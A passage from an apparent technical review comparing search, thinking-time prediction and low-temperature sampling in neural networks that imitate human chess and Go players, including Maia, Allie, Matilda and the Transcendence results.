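Swapping the two distributions inside the KL divergence gives a related penalty that is easier to calculate with. It makes the final probability of each move proportional to P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), a form that Jacob and colleagues use for the card game Hanabi. In the example, the ratio of A's probability to B's is 2 × exp(−0.06/λ). A is 1.5 times as likely as B when λ is 0.2, and B is 1.7 times as likely as A when λ is 0.05. The prediction switches from A to B as λ falls below about 0.087, where exp(0.06/λ)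 equals 2.

The penalty in MCTS leads instead to y(a) = λP(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add to 1. If all the other moves in the example have a value of 0.50, the top move changes at a λ of about 0.092, so the simpler exponential form is a good guide to when the change happens. The two forms differ more on bad moves. As λ falls, the MCTS form reduces the probabilities of these moves much more slowly than the exponential form does, so it leaves more weight on inferior moves that humans like to play.

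### Why the two tests disagree

Jacob and colleagues tried five values of c_puct on each network, using test positions filtered much as in the Maia study. They also trained their own network on professional Go games. The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.1 points or less.

| Players predicted | No search | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
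| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

In every row, a mild search helps, but a search with too weak a penalty hurts. The gain at 1100 is small enough that picking the best of five settings could account for part of it, but the gains at 1500 and 1900 are well beyond the margin of error.

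The best settings keep the search close to the human policy. With 50 rollouts, λ is about a seventh of c_puct, and a move half as probable as the favourite needs a lead in value of roughly 0.7λ to overtake it. For players rated 1900, the best c_puct is 2, which makes the required lead about 0.2 on the scale from −1 to +1, or 10 percentage points of expected score. For players rated 1100 or 1500, the best c_puct is 5 and the required lead is about 25 percentage points. When c_puct is 0.5, a lead of 2.5 points is enough, so the search overrides the human policy for advantages that few players would notice.

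Jacob and colleagues attribute the earlier loss of accuracy to "the parameters of a standard engine", citing a second report that the Maia researchers published in 2020. The explanation is plausible because a standard engine is designed to win, not to stay close to amateur play. However, it is an inference, since McIlroy-Young and colleagues' paper doesn't give its search settings.

The constant may not fully explain why McIlroy-Young and colleagues lost 5 to 10 points. Even the weakest penalty in the table led to a loss of at most 3.7 points, and their shorter search should have stayed closer to the policy for any given constant. They also found that adding rollouts made no difference, even though more rollouts weaken the penalty.

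Two other features of short searches could have contributed. Grill and colleagues note that visit counts are a coarse measure when there are few rollouts, because a search may find a good move but run out of rollouts before the counts reflect it. Programs also differ in the value they assign to untried moves, which are still the majority after 10 rollouts. Some treat an untried move as a loss, and others give it the current average for the position. Jacob and colleagues used the average over the moves already tried.

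The second test does show that the first can't rule out search as an aid to prediction, because the same networks become more or less accurate depending on how the search is set up.

### Where search helps most

Search improves predictions more for stronger players, and the best constant falls as the rating rises. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value. When they used each network to predict players at other levels, search helped even more if the players were stronger than those in the network's training data. Adding search to the 1100 network therefore changes its moves in a way that partly resembles human improvement.

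The gains also grow when players have more time. For players rated 1900, the best search added 0.8 points in games with 3 minutes per player, 1.3 with 5 minutes and 1.7 with 10. It added 2.2 points when players had 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, though relatively few games used that limit. For players rated 1500, the gain rose from 0.2 points at 3 minutes to 0.7 at 10.

Differences between the players could explain part of this pattern, since Lichess rates blitz and slower games separately. But the gain also rose at both levels between 3-minute and 5-minute games, which are both blitz and share one rating. People with more time to calculate evidently play moves that a search predicts better.

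Search can also improve the probabilities assigned to moves, as well as the choice of the most likely one. Jacob and colleagues couldn't measure this from visit counts, because a search sometimes gives no visits to the move the human played, which makes the logarithmic loss infinite. They computed the probabilities from Grill and colleagues' formula instead. Measured this way, search lowered the loss from 1.476 to 1.465 for players rated 1500 and from 1.440 to 1.418 for those rated 1900. The gain at 1900 is modest, equivalent to a drop in perplexity from 4.22 to 4.13. When the constant was 0.5, search made the loss worse at both levels.

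Search changes playing strength far more than it changes prediction accuracy. Jacob and colleagues also wanted stronger play, because Maia 1900 is weaker than the people it imitates. They had the network play 1,000 games against itself at each c_puct setting, with search on one side only and both sides sampling moves from their final probabilities. The side with search scored 72% when c_puct was 10, 88% when it was 2 and 94% when it was 0.5. Some of this advantage could come from search screening out unlikely blunders that the raw policy occasionally plays. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes such blunders much rarer, the scores were 62%, 86% and 95%.

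Playing strength kept rising as the penalty weakened, but accuracy at predicting human moves peaked and then fell. The setting that won 94% of the points predicted human moves less accurately than the model did without search.

The result in Go makes it less likely that the chess gains come from a quirk of the Maia networks. Jacob and colleagues trained their Go network on about 73,000 professional games played up to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. Without search, it was as accurate as the best earlier predictor, and search added 0.7 percentage points. KataGo, a strong Go engine trained mainly to win, matched only 35 to 43% of professional moves.

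Search did not clearly improve prediction in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move simultaneously. A one-step search with a suitable penalty predicted human moves about as well as imitation alone, while scoring 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitation policy. So even when the humans in the data plan, adding a search may not improve predictions of their moves.

### Inferring how much a player searches

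A fixed search treats every decision alike, but a player may calculate for a minute on one move and recapture instantly on the next. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the length of the search as an unknown quantity and estimate it from the moves. Their model assumes that before each move, a player draws a budget β, which is a number of rollouts, and then plays according to a search of that length:

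probability of a move = Σ p(β | group) × probability of the move after β rollouts.

The sum is over the possible search budgets. A group might be all players in a certain rating range. Suppose a network gives move B a probability of 30% without search and 60% after a long search, and players in one group choose B 45% of the time. An equal mixture of the two budgets matches that rate. Training finds the mixture that makes the group's moves most probable over many positions.

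A single search of 100 rollouts gives the predictions for every smaller budget too, because it passes through each shorter search on the way. This saves the compute of running a separate search for each budget.

The usual alternative, the Boltzmann model, treats mistakes as random noise added to a correct evaluation, so the probability of an error depends only on how much worse the move is, not on how hard the better move was to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas first compared the two on simulated agents in a maze, which looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. Their method recovered these depths almost exactly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model.

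For chess, they trained a small network on about 6 million moves and fitted the budgets on a separate set of about 75,000 moves labeled with ratings and time controls.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42.06% |
| The same search of 100 rollouts for everyone | 43.64% |
| Inferred values of c_puct, by the player's rating | 43.77% |
| Inferred budgets, by the player's rating | 44.17% |
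| Inferred budgets, by the opponent's rating | 44.17% |
| Inferred budgets, by time control | 44.15% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding a search, and letting its length vary adds about half a point. The information used to define the groups makes little difference, which suggests that the extra accuracy comes more from mixing short and long searches than from knowing a player's group.

The budgets are more informative than the accuracies. They are larger for higher-rated players, higher-rated opponents and longer time controls, as we would expect if they measure how much a player thinks.

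However, the maze agents ran the algorithm that the model assumes, whereas nobody knows whether chess players do anything like MCTS. An inferred budget measures how much search must be added to this network to predict a group's moves. A network trained on players of all levels predicts something like average play, and strong players depart from the average towards better moves. Search would reproduce those moves even if the players had simply recognised them, so the budget would rise with rating whether or not stronger players searched more. The trend with the opponent's rating could have the same explanation, because strong players mostly face each other.

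### Adding an engine to Maia-3

The searches described so far use the imitation network's own value estimate. In *Matilda*, Jason Carlson instead gives the predictor the results of a search by Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human. Stockfish evaluates the 16 moves that the medium-sized Maia-3 rates most probable, which include the human's move at least 99.7% of the time. A small network then compares these moves, using Maia-3's scores, Stockfish's evaluations and the time control, and adds a correction to each move's Maia-3 score. As in UniMaia, the corrections start at zero and the original network stays unchanged.

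Matilda uses the games to learn when an engine's evaluation helps predict a person's move, rather than balancing value against human habit with a fixed formula.

Carlson tested the system on about 1.56 million decisions by players rated above 2500. The first column of figures below gives the reduction in log loss relative to Maia-3 in blitz games. The other two columns come from a smaller experiment that compared versions of the system trained on the same data with and without an engine's evaluations, using Stockfish for one column and Leela for the other.

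| Rating of player | Matilda, compared with Maia-3 | Effect of Stockfish's evaluations | Effect of Leela's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700–2800 | 0.4% | not tested | not tested |
| 2800–2900 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.6% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 3000 and above | 18.5% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

In the top group, blitz accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The version without an engine improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent, so nearly all of the gain depends on the engine's evaluations. Results were similar with Leela, which searches by MCTS, so the gain does not depend on how Stockfish in particular works.

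The jump at 2800 coincides with a change in the data, so it may not mark a threshold where calculation begins to matter. Carlson ran Stockfish on all positions from players rated 2800 or above. Below that level, he ran it only on rapid games by players above 2500. Matilda therefore had no search results for blitz players between 2500 and 2800, or for anyone below 2500, where its predictions are almost the same as Maia-3's. The experiment did not test whether an engine would help to predict ordinary players.

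### Human calculation or an imperfect network

Adding a search improves predictions when its results contain information about the human's move that the network missed. The human may have calculated something that the network could not, or may have recognised the right move at a glance while the network was too small or too poorly trained to do the same. A search finds the good move in both cases, so a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

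Carlson argues that Matilda's gains reflect calculation by elite players. The main evidence comes from positions where Maia-3's top prediction is a tactical error, at least a pawn worse than the best candidate. Players rated above 2800 avoided the predicted move in 69% of these positions, and players above 3000 in 83%, against 35% in general. When they played Stockfish's top move instead, the engine's evaluations reduced the loss by 41%.

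That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because it comes from only 886 of about 49,000 positions, which supply well under half of the net gain. Much more comes from positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was sound and the player chose Stockfish's top move. The analysis also sorts positions by what the player did, so any model that shifts probability towards the engine's top move will look better where the player chose that move and worse elsewhere. Matilda was about 4% worse where players chose something else. The overall gain shows that elite players choose engine-approved moves more often than Maia-3 predicts, but it doesn't show how they find those moves.

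Maia-3 is also probably a weak predictor at this level. Its training data grouped everyone rated above 2600 together and included no more games from that group than from a single 100-point range lower down. When Carlson raised the rating input from 2400 to 3200 in a middlegame position, the probability of the top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27, a change too large for so little data to justify.

The version without an engine partly answers this objection. It was trained on the same elite games and barely improved, so more data alone did not fix the problem. But it could only adjust the output of an unchanged Maia-3, using a 1.7-million-parameter network. If Maia-3's internal representation of the board misses a tactic, a small network added on top is unlikely to recover it. A large network trained from the start on elite games might need much less help from an engine.

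The effect of the clock also counts against Carlson's reading. If the engine's contribution stood in for human calculation, it should shrink when players have little time to calculate. But Matilda's advantage over Maia-3 was 4.1% when players had less than 10 seconds left and 2.6% when they had more than a minute. This comparison isn't decisive, because it measures the whole system and the mix of players differs between the two conditions, but the trend is the opposite of the one in the time-control results for Maia.

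Cheating could also inflate the figures. Engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules supplied at least three-quarters of the raw data above 3000. Carlson removed them, which left 105 players in the test at that level, 91% of whom became easier to predict. Any undetected engine users would still make Stockfish look like a good model of human thought.

Carlson's experiment in Go avoids that problem. It applies the same design to a network that imitates human Go players, with KataGo as the engine. KataGo's evaluations reduced the loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go programs existed, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. The earlier professionals could not have copied or studied such a program, so they found the moves it rates highly through their own skill.

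For strong amateurs, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The difference from professionals may be partly due to the search procedures, which were not the same, and the one used for amateurs scored only about a third of the candidate moves. But Go players at that level do read ahead. If the null result is right, adding search can fail to improve predictions of people's moves even when those people calculate, perhaps because the imitation network already predicts the outcome of their calculations.

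If search helps mostly by making up for weaknesses in the network, its gains should shrink as networks improve. The results so far fit this. A search of 100 rollouts added 1.6 points to Jacob, Gupta and Andreas's network, which was right 42% of the time. The best searches added 0.2 to 1.1 points to the Maia networks, which were right 51 to 53% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues' adaptive search added 0.2 points to Allie's 55.7%. The players, test sets and searches all differ, so this is only a rough trend.

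Better networks have also produced larger gains than search. For players rated around 1900, the best search improved Maia by 1.1 points, while in Johnson's test the large Maia-3 beat Maia-2 by 4.9 points without search.

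## Search that lasts as long as a human would think

The searches added to Maia ran for a fixed number of rollouts, however easy or hard the position was. Zhang and colleagues instead let Allie search longer in positions where it predicts that a human would think longer. In games against people on Lichess, Allie's playing strength was closer to its opponents' with this adaptive search than with a fixed one. The two searches were equally accurate at predicting human moves.

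### Three predictions from one network

Allie is a transformer with 355 million parameters that processes a chess game the way a language model processes text. Its vocabulary consists mainly of the 1,968 possible chess moves, each written as a starting and a landing square. The sequence for each game begins with the two players' ratings, encoded with the blended embeddings described earlier, and the time control. The moves follow in order.

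Allie receives a game as a sequence of moves rather than a board, so it has to infer where the pieces stand. It does this reliably. Its most probable move was legal in essentially every position from human games and in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves. In the random games, the figure fell to 96.6% when the king was in check.

Zhang and colleagues started with the weights of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained Allie on 91 million Lichess blitz games from 2022, going through them about 40 times. The supply of games limited Allie more than its size did. Doubling the parameters raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, while halving the games lowered it by 1.0.

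For each position, Allie predicts the human's move, the number of seconds the human will take and the winner of the game. Training reduces the sum, over all moves in all games, of

−log p(mᵢ) + (t̂ᵢ − tᵢ)² + (v̂ᵢ − v)².

Here p(mᵢ) is the probability Allie gave to the move played, t̂ᵢ and tᵢ are the predicted and actual thinking times, and v̂ᵢ is the predicted result. The actual result v is 1 if White won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black won. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the times to have a variance of 1 and gave the three terms equal weight.

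Suppose Allie gives the played move a probability of 50%, its predicted thinking time is off by half a standard deviation, and it predicts a result of +0.2 in a game that White wins. The three terms are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 1.58.

Because the time term is a squared error, the best prediction is the average time. If half of all players would move after 1 second and the other half after 9, Allie should predict 5 seconds, even though none of them would move after exactly 5 seconds.

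Allie can also resign, since its vocabulary includes resignation. It does so when resignation is more probable than any legal move and the value estimate for its side is below −0.9. Under this rule, it resigned in 86.4% of the test positions where the human had resigned and in 0.1% of those where the human had played on.

### Turning seconds into rollouts

Before each move, adaptive search sets the number of rollouts to

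N = ⌊c · t̂⌋,

where t̂ is the predicted thinking time in seconds, c is a constant and the brackets mean rounding down. Zhang and colleagues chose c so that the average position gets 50 rollouts. They counted rollouts instead of letting the search run for t̂ seconds so that Allie's strength would not depend on the speed of the computer.

In the Maia experiments, lengthening the search also weakened the penalty for leaving the human policy. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by raising the exploration constant in proportion to √N, which keeps the penalty's strength, λ, constant. A longer search can then move further from the human policy only if it changes the estimated values of the moves.

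Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average predicted time is 5 seconds, so that c is 10, and that λ is 0.2. In an easy position, the opponent has just captured a knight and a pawn can recapture. The policy gives the recapture a 95% probability, and the predicted time is 0.8 seconds, so Allie runs 8 rollouts. Nearly all of them go through the recapture, and Allie plays the move it would have played without searching.

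In the critical position from the earlier example, White's queen can take a pawn, but a quiet reply then traps the queen. The policy gives the capture 60%, castling 30% and all other moves combined 10%. Allie predicts that a human would think for 20 seconds, so it runs 200 rollouts.

After only 8 rollouts, the search might not have found the trap and might still value the capture at +0.30, against +0.10 for castling and 0 for the other moves. The formula for the final share of visits, λP/(α − Q), would then give the capture 78% and castling 17%. After 200 rollouts, the search has found the trap and lowered the capture's value to, say, −0.40, so the capture's share falls to 20% and castling's rises to 69%. The penalty is equally strong in both cases, so the change comes entirely from what the extra rollouts found.

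### How accurate the three predictions are

Adaptive search raised Allie's accuracy at predicting moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, as did a fixed search of 50 rollouts. The gain came from players rated about 2300 and above. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that search is crucial for modelling experts, but, as with the earlier results, the search could also be making up for patterns that the network failed to learn.

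The predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with the actual ones, so they account for about half of the variance. Some of this correlation probably reflects the time control and the stage of the game rather than the difficulty of the position, since people generally move faster in a 3-minute game than in a 5-minute one and Allie's input includes the time control. The test excluded moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

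When humans thought for a long time, Allie usually predicted a shorter time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the many quick moves in blitz, which pull the model's predictions toward shorter times. Any model that predicts averages will show the same pattern, because a person who spends 30 seconds on a move has usually taken longer than most people would in that position.

The search also depends on the value estimate, which Allie learned only from the results of human games. In decisive games between players rated within 10 points of each other, Allie picked the winner from middlegame positions 65.6% of the time. Stockfish, which evaluates the position without information about the players, was right 62.9% of the time. When the ratings differed by more than 100 points, Allie was right 79.3% of the time and Stockfish 69.9%.

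In one opening position, Stockfish gave Black a 77% chance of winning, while Allie gave White a 79% chance. Black had the better position but needed a series of precise moves to keep the advantage, and lost within five moves. In an endgame, Allie favoured Black even though White had an extra queen. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Allie's estimate reflected signs in the earlier moves that White was short of time.

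Allie's value estimate is weaker on checkmates and sacrifices. In one middlegame, it gave Black a 67% chance of winning when White could win by sacrificing the queen, and the human player made that sacrifice. Search can correct this kind of error because it looks a few moves ahead, to positions where the benefit of the sacrifice is visible on the board.

### Games against people

Zhang and colleagues tested Allie in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They compared four versions of Allie with the original Maia, using the Maia network closest to the opponent's rating. The first version of Allie sampled moves from the policy, with its rating input set to the opponent's rating. The second added fixed search to this policy, and the third added adaptive search. The fourth, called greedy, always played the policy's most probable move, with its rating input set to 2500 for every opponent.

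The researchers sorted opponents into groups 200 rating points wide and calculated each bot's performance rating against each group. A performance rating is the opponents' average rating plus an adjustment for the bot's score. The adjustment is zero for a score of 50% and 193 points for a score of 75%. The calibration error is the gap between the performance rating and the opponents' average.

| Bot | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
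|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, policy only | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie roughly matched players rated below 2100 but scored only 11.1% against those above 2400. Adaptive search almost closed that gap, but it made the match in strength slightly worse against players rated 1100, because the policy was already a little too strong for them and search made it stronger.

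The greedy version's mean error is a poor measure of greedy play, because its rating input was wrong for most opponents. The input was right against players rated 2500, and there greedy play performed 124 points better than sampling from the policy. Part of the policy's weakness at that level therefore comes from occasionally sampling an unlikely bad move, which Allie can avoid without search. Fixed search performed only 58 points better than greedy play, while adaptive search performed 268 points better than greedy play.

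### How much the strength figures can bear

Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these ratings and do not report how many games each bot played against each group. If the games had been spread evenly over the five bots and eight rating groups, each bot would have played about 187 games per group. The 95% margin of error on the performance rating of a bot scoring near 50% would then be about 50 points. With 50 games per group it would be nearly 100 points, and with 20 games about 150.

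The top group probably had fewer games than an even spread would give it, because only 0.4% of Lichess players are rated 2500 or higher. The reported scores may also reflect a small number of games. Allie's 11.1% against players above 2400 equals one point from nine games, and Maia's 12.5% equals one point from eight, although larger samples can produce the same percentages.

Against players rated 2500, the advantage of adaptive over fixed search is large enough that about 25 games by each version would make chance an unlikely explanation. The 58-point advantage of fixed search over greedy play would need nearly 400 games by each version, so it could easily be luck. Both estimates treat every game as independent, but participants played about three games each on average, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

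Chance also inflates the mean calibration error, because errors in either direction count as positive. A perfectly calibrated bot would show a mean error of about 20 points with 187 games per group, and about 40 with 50 games per group. Adaptive search's mean error of 49 points may therefore be close to the lowest this study could have produced. Roughly half of its advantage over fixed search in mean error comes from the top group, where the number of games matters most.

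Zhang and colleagues write that Allie has "the strength of a fellow grandmaster" against opponents rated 2500, which they call the usual threshold for that level. The threshold applies to FIDE ratings, and Lichess ratings are often higher. FIDE also requires norms, which are sufficiently strong results in qualifying tournaments. In October 2026, ChessBase's *Second GM norm puts 11-year-old Shogdzhiev on course for historic achievement* reported that Roman Shogdzhiev still needed a third norm for the title. Allie played about evenly with some of the strongest players on Lichess in online blitz, which is impressive for a model that learned only from human games but is different from meeting the standard for a grandmaster.

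### What the opponents noticed

In a survey after the games, 28.9% of participants strongly agreed that Allie played like a human, compared with 24.8% for Maia. All of them knew they were playing a bot, which may have affected their answers.

Players often complained that Allie blundered late in the game. One opponent, rated 2038, wrote that the policy-only version gave up a piece in what looked like a bad sacrifice, with no follow-up to justify it. Zhang and colleagues contrast these complaints with Allie's accuracy at predicting human moves, which rises towards the end of the game. Both can be true because many late moves are easy to predict, and a single blunder can lose a game while barely affecting average accuracy.

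Players also noticed that Allie sometimes took a long time to move when only one move was reasonable. An opponent rated 1998 reported waiting a few seconds for the adaptive version to take a rook at the end of a combination. The player wrote that a human would have seen the capture coming a move earlier and played it at once. People can calculate in advance and then play several moves quickly. Adaptive search sets the number of rollouts separately for each move, based on the predicted thinking time. When that prediction is too long, the opponent waits while Allie runs rollouts for a decision a human would already have made.

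### Thinking time as a guide to where search pays

Fixed and adaptive search use the same average number of rollouts and the same penalty, so any real difference in strength comes from how they divide the rollouts among positions. Russek and colleagues had found that people think longer in positions where a deeper search improves more on a shallow one. Allie's results support this finding, since a search that follows predicted human thinking times plays better with the same amount of computation.

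The results give much less reason to believe that people calculate the way the search does. Fixed and adaptive search predicted human moves with virtually the same accuracy at every rating level. If rollouts resembled human calculation, moving them to the positions where people think hardest should have made Allie better at predicting what people play there.

It's also unclear whether human thinking time is a better guide to how much to search than other signs of difficulty. The study didn't test setting the number of rollouts by another sign, such as how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the moves. If that worked just as well, it would suggest that search should concentrate on hard positions and that human thinking time is just one way to find them.

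The number of rollouts per second is also an assumption. Zhang and colleagues set it to give an average of 50 rollouts, without fitting it to human moves, and used the same rate for beginners and experts. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas estimated search budgets from the moves people played, and found larger budgets for stronger players. None of the work described here checks whether the budget that best explains a move grows with the time the player spent on it.

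### Later models of thinking time

ChessMimic, Johnson's system with separate networks for each rating range, includes networks that predict thinking time. They take in both players' remaining time and assign a probability to each of 30 ranges of thinking time. Johnson uses the average predicted time only to make the bot pause realistically, since ChessMimic doesn't search.

On 89,299 positions chosen with Allie's filters, ChessMimic's predicted thinking times correlated at 0.41 with the actual times, well below Allie's 0.697. This is surprising because ChessMimic takes the clock times as input. Johnson says Allie does too, but in Zhang and colleagues' formulas, Allie's predictions depend only on the moves so far, the ratings and the time control.

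Johnson suggests two reasons for the gap. First, ChessMimic's Brier score loss limits the penalty for failing to predict a very long think, whereas Allie's squared-error loss does not. Second, each ChessMimic network is trained on players from only one rating range, so it can't learn how time use varies with skill. The second reason is less convincing, because the system picks the network that matches the player's rating and so can still give different predictions for different levels. Allie also uses the whole game so far, while ChessMimic uses only the last 12 plies. The two correlations come from different games, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with the models.

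The researchers' code page, ippolito-cmu's *Allie the Chess Bot*, now directs users to a second version of Allie with better performance, faster inference and support for all time controls. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, reports that this version is much larger, with 5.6 billion parameters, and reads the clocks. Marcus built a rival bot, Chessbook-1, and devised the tests that compare the two.

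In those tests, Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of human moves on 28,000 blitz positions from September 2026, and Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 both matched 57.3%. The differences are within the margin of error, even though Allie 2.0 has about 70 times as many parameters as the large Maia-3. On positions from all time controls, which Maia-3 was not designed for, Allie 2.0's match rate was about one percentage point higher than those of the other two models at most rating levels.

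Marcus also reports that Allie 2.0's strength drifts from the intended level at low and high ratings, and scores it 48 out of 100 for matching strength, below Maia-3's 56. The original Allie needed search to match strong players, but it is unclear whether Allie 2.0 still uses it. The researchers may have sped up inference by dropping the search or by making it more efficient, since the original code ran it very slowly. Marcus compared the probabilities that each network gives to the legal moves, so the results may not apply to a version with search.

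Allie 2.0 predicts thinking time independently of the move, which Marcus considers a weakness. A player who finds a surprising sacrifice has probably thought for longer than one who makes the obvious recapture in the same position. The original Allie has the same limitation, which is unavoidable for adaptive search because the predicted time determines how long Allie searches before choosing a move.

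### Playing worse in a hurry

People make serious mistakes more often when they are short of time. Johnson had Stockfish evaluate 100,000 human moves and counted those that lost the equivalent of at least two pawns. Players made these blunders on 8.5% of moves with more than two minutes left, and on 15.0% with less than five seconds. The share of moves that lost the equivalent of at least one pawn changed much less, so haste mainly turns moderate errors into severe ones. Some of the increase may reflect the positions, because players tend to run short of time late in complicated games.

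In *Otter* (2026), adding the clock and time control to a model that already used earlier moves improved its predictions by 2.38 percentage points. The predictions improved in all 11 rating groups, including the weakest. Search added only 0.2 percentage points to Allie's accuracy, although the models differ too much for a direct comparison.

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares a model that takes the clock time as input with one that does not. When players were critically short of time, the model without the clock played too well, losing on average about 0.15 pawns less per move than the humans did. The model with the clock came within 0.014 pawns of the human average.

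The same experiment separates the effect of the clock from that of the position. On 183,426 positions where players were in time trouble, the model given the clock blundered about as often as the humans. When the researchers kept the positions but changed the model's inputs to show a player who had plenty of time and had been moving at a comfortable pace, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

Adaptive search also has a problem under time pressure. In the most hurried positions, people moved after 1.2 seconds on average. The model given the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and the model without it predicted 3.1. If Allie, which is not given the clock, makes similar errors, it will run more than twice as many rollouts as it should when its opponents have the least time to calculate.

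A model can play worse under time pressure without computing less. ChessMimic's moves get worse when its clock input drops, even though it does no search and performs the same calculations whatever the clock shows.

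## How low-temperature sampling lets a model outplay the players it copies

A model trained only on weak players' games can play better than any of them, without explicit search or further training. All it takes is a lower temperature when drawing moves from the policy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network on players rated up to 1000 and found that it played at a level of about 1450 when it almost always chose its most probable move. (This is a different team from the one that built Allie.)

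Their explanation is that the most probable move is the one players would choose most often. If players go wrong in different ways, they choose the good move more often than any single mistake, but if they tend to make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the most probable move.

### What temperature does to the policy

Sampling at temperature τ replaces each move's probability p(a) with

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ),

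where the sum runs over all legal moves. At τ = 1 the policy stays as it is. If one move is twice as probable as another, lowering τ to 0.5 makes it four times as probable, and lowering τ to 0.1 makes it 1,024 times as probable. Temperatures above 1 narrow the gap. As τ approaches 0, the top move takes all the probability, which gives greedy play.

Adjusting the temperature doesn't change how the model ranks the moves, so its move-matching accuracy stays the same, but its playing strength can shift by hundreds of rating points.

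The temperature can also vary from position to position. The training method in *Beyond Search-Imitation* sets it to the entropy of the network's predicted chances of a win, draw and loss. The entropy is 0 when the result is certain and about 1.1 when all three results are equally likely, so the network almost always plays its most probable move once a game is decided.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write the formula differently, as exp(p(a)/τ) divided by the sum of exp(p(b)/τ) over all moves. At τ = 1, this version would change probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% to about 29%, 24%, 24% and 24%, while the standard formula would leave them unchanged. In their experiments, τ = 1 means the original distribution, so they presumably used the standard formula there. Their proofs depend only on the limit as τ approaches 0, where the two formulas agree.

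### Why a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher

Suppose k players supply the training data, and player i chooses move a in position x with probability f_i(a|x). If every player is equally likely to have faced each position, a network with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent learns their average,

f̄(a|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(a|x).

Let r(x, a) be the quality of a move, such as the chance of winning after it, and let R(f) be the average quality of moves drawn from f over a set of test positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues define transcendence as

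R(model) > max R(f_i),

which means that the model does better than the best of the players.

A perfect imitator can't outplay the best of the players it copies at temperature τ = 1. Drawing a move from f̄ is the same as picking a player at random and copying that player's move, so R(f̄) is the average of the players' own scores and can't be higher than the best of them. If three players have average winning chances of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, the imitator gets 0.45.

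The proof covers single moves in a fixed set of positions, so its result may not hold for whole games. Suppose one player always survives the opening but loses the endgame, and another does the reverse, so neither ever wins. A model that picks one of them at random to copy in the opening, and picks again for the endgame, gets through both in a quarter of its games. Because ratings come from whole games, the proof doesn't rule out an imitator at τ = 1 with a higher rating than the best player it copies. In the chess experiment, however, the models surpassed their players only at low temperatures.

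### Greedy play as a vote

In a blog post about the work, Zhang and Malach (2024) imagine a beginner playing in front of an auditorium full of players rated 1000. Before each move, everyone in the audience shouts a suggestion, and the beginner plays the loudest one. Each audience member blunders once or twice a game, but rarely at the same moment as most of the others, so the beginner plays better than any of them would alone.

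Greedy play works like a vote because the average policy f̄ combines the players' preferences. Greedy play chooses the move with the most support, even if that support is much less than half of the total.

A model that averages several players can pick the good move even when each of them prefers a mistake. Suppose two players each choose the good move 45% of the time. The other 55% of the time, the first plays a bad capture and the second plays a bad retreat. Greedy imitation of either player would always play that player's mistake. In the average of the two, the good move has 45% and each mistake has 27.5%, so greedy play always picks the good move.

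Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that if greedy play beats the best player, then so does sampling at every temperature below some threshold. They also work out two cases where greedy play must beat the best player.

The first case involves only one player. Suppose this player finds the best move 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 30 legal moves, one of which is best. The best move then has a probability of 10% plus a thirtieth of the remaining 90%, or 13%, and every other move has 3%. A greedy copy always picks the most likely move, so it plays perfectly even though the player goes wrong in 87% of positions.

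In the second case, each player moves perfectly in some kinds of position and at random in the rest. If ten such players each master a different tenth of all positions, the best move again has a 13% probability and each other move has 3%, so greedy play is again perfect.

Both results depend on mistakes being spread evenly over all the moves, but real chess mistakes usually look attractive in some way. For example, a move that wins a pawn but loses the queen tempts many players for the same reason.

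### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

In two invented positions, the good move gives a 0.6 chance of winning and any mistake gives a 0.3 chance. In both, 40% of players find the good move. The other 60% divide equally among three mistakes in the first position and all make the same mistake in the second.

| Temperature | Good move, scattered mistakes | Chance of winning | Good move, shared mistake | Chance of winning |
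|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | 0.40 | 43% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.47 | 31% | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 84% | 0.55 | 16% | 0.35 |
| near 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0% | 0.30 |

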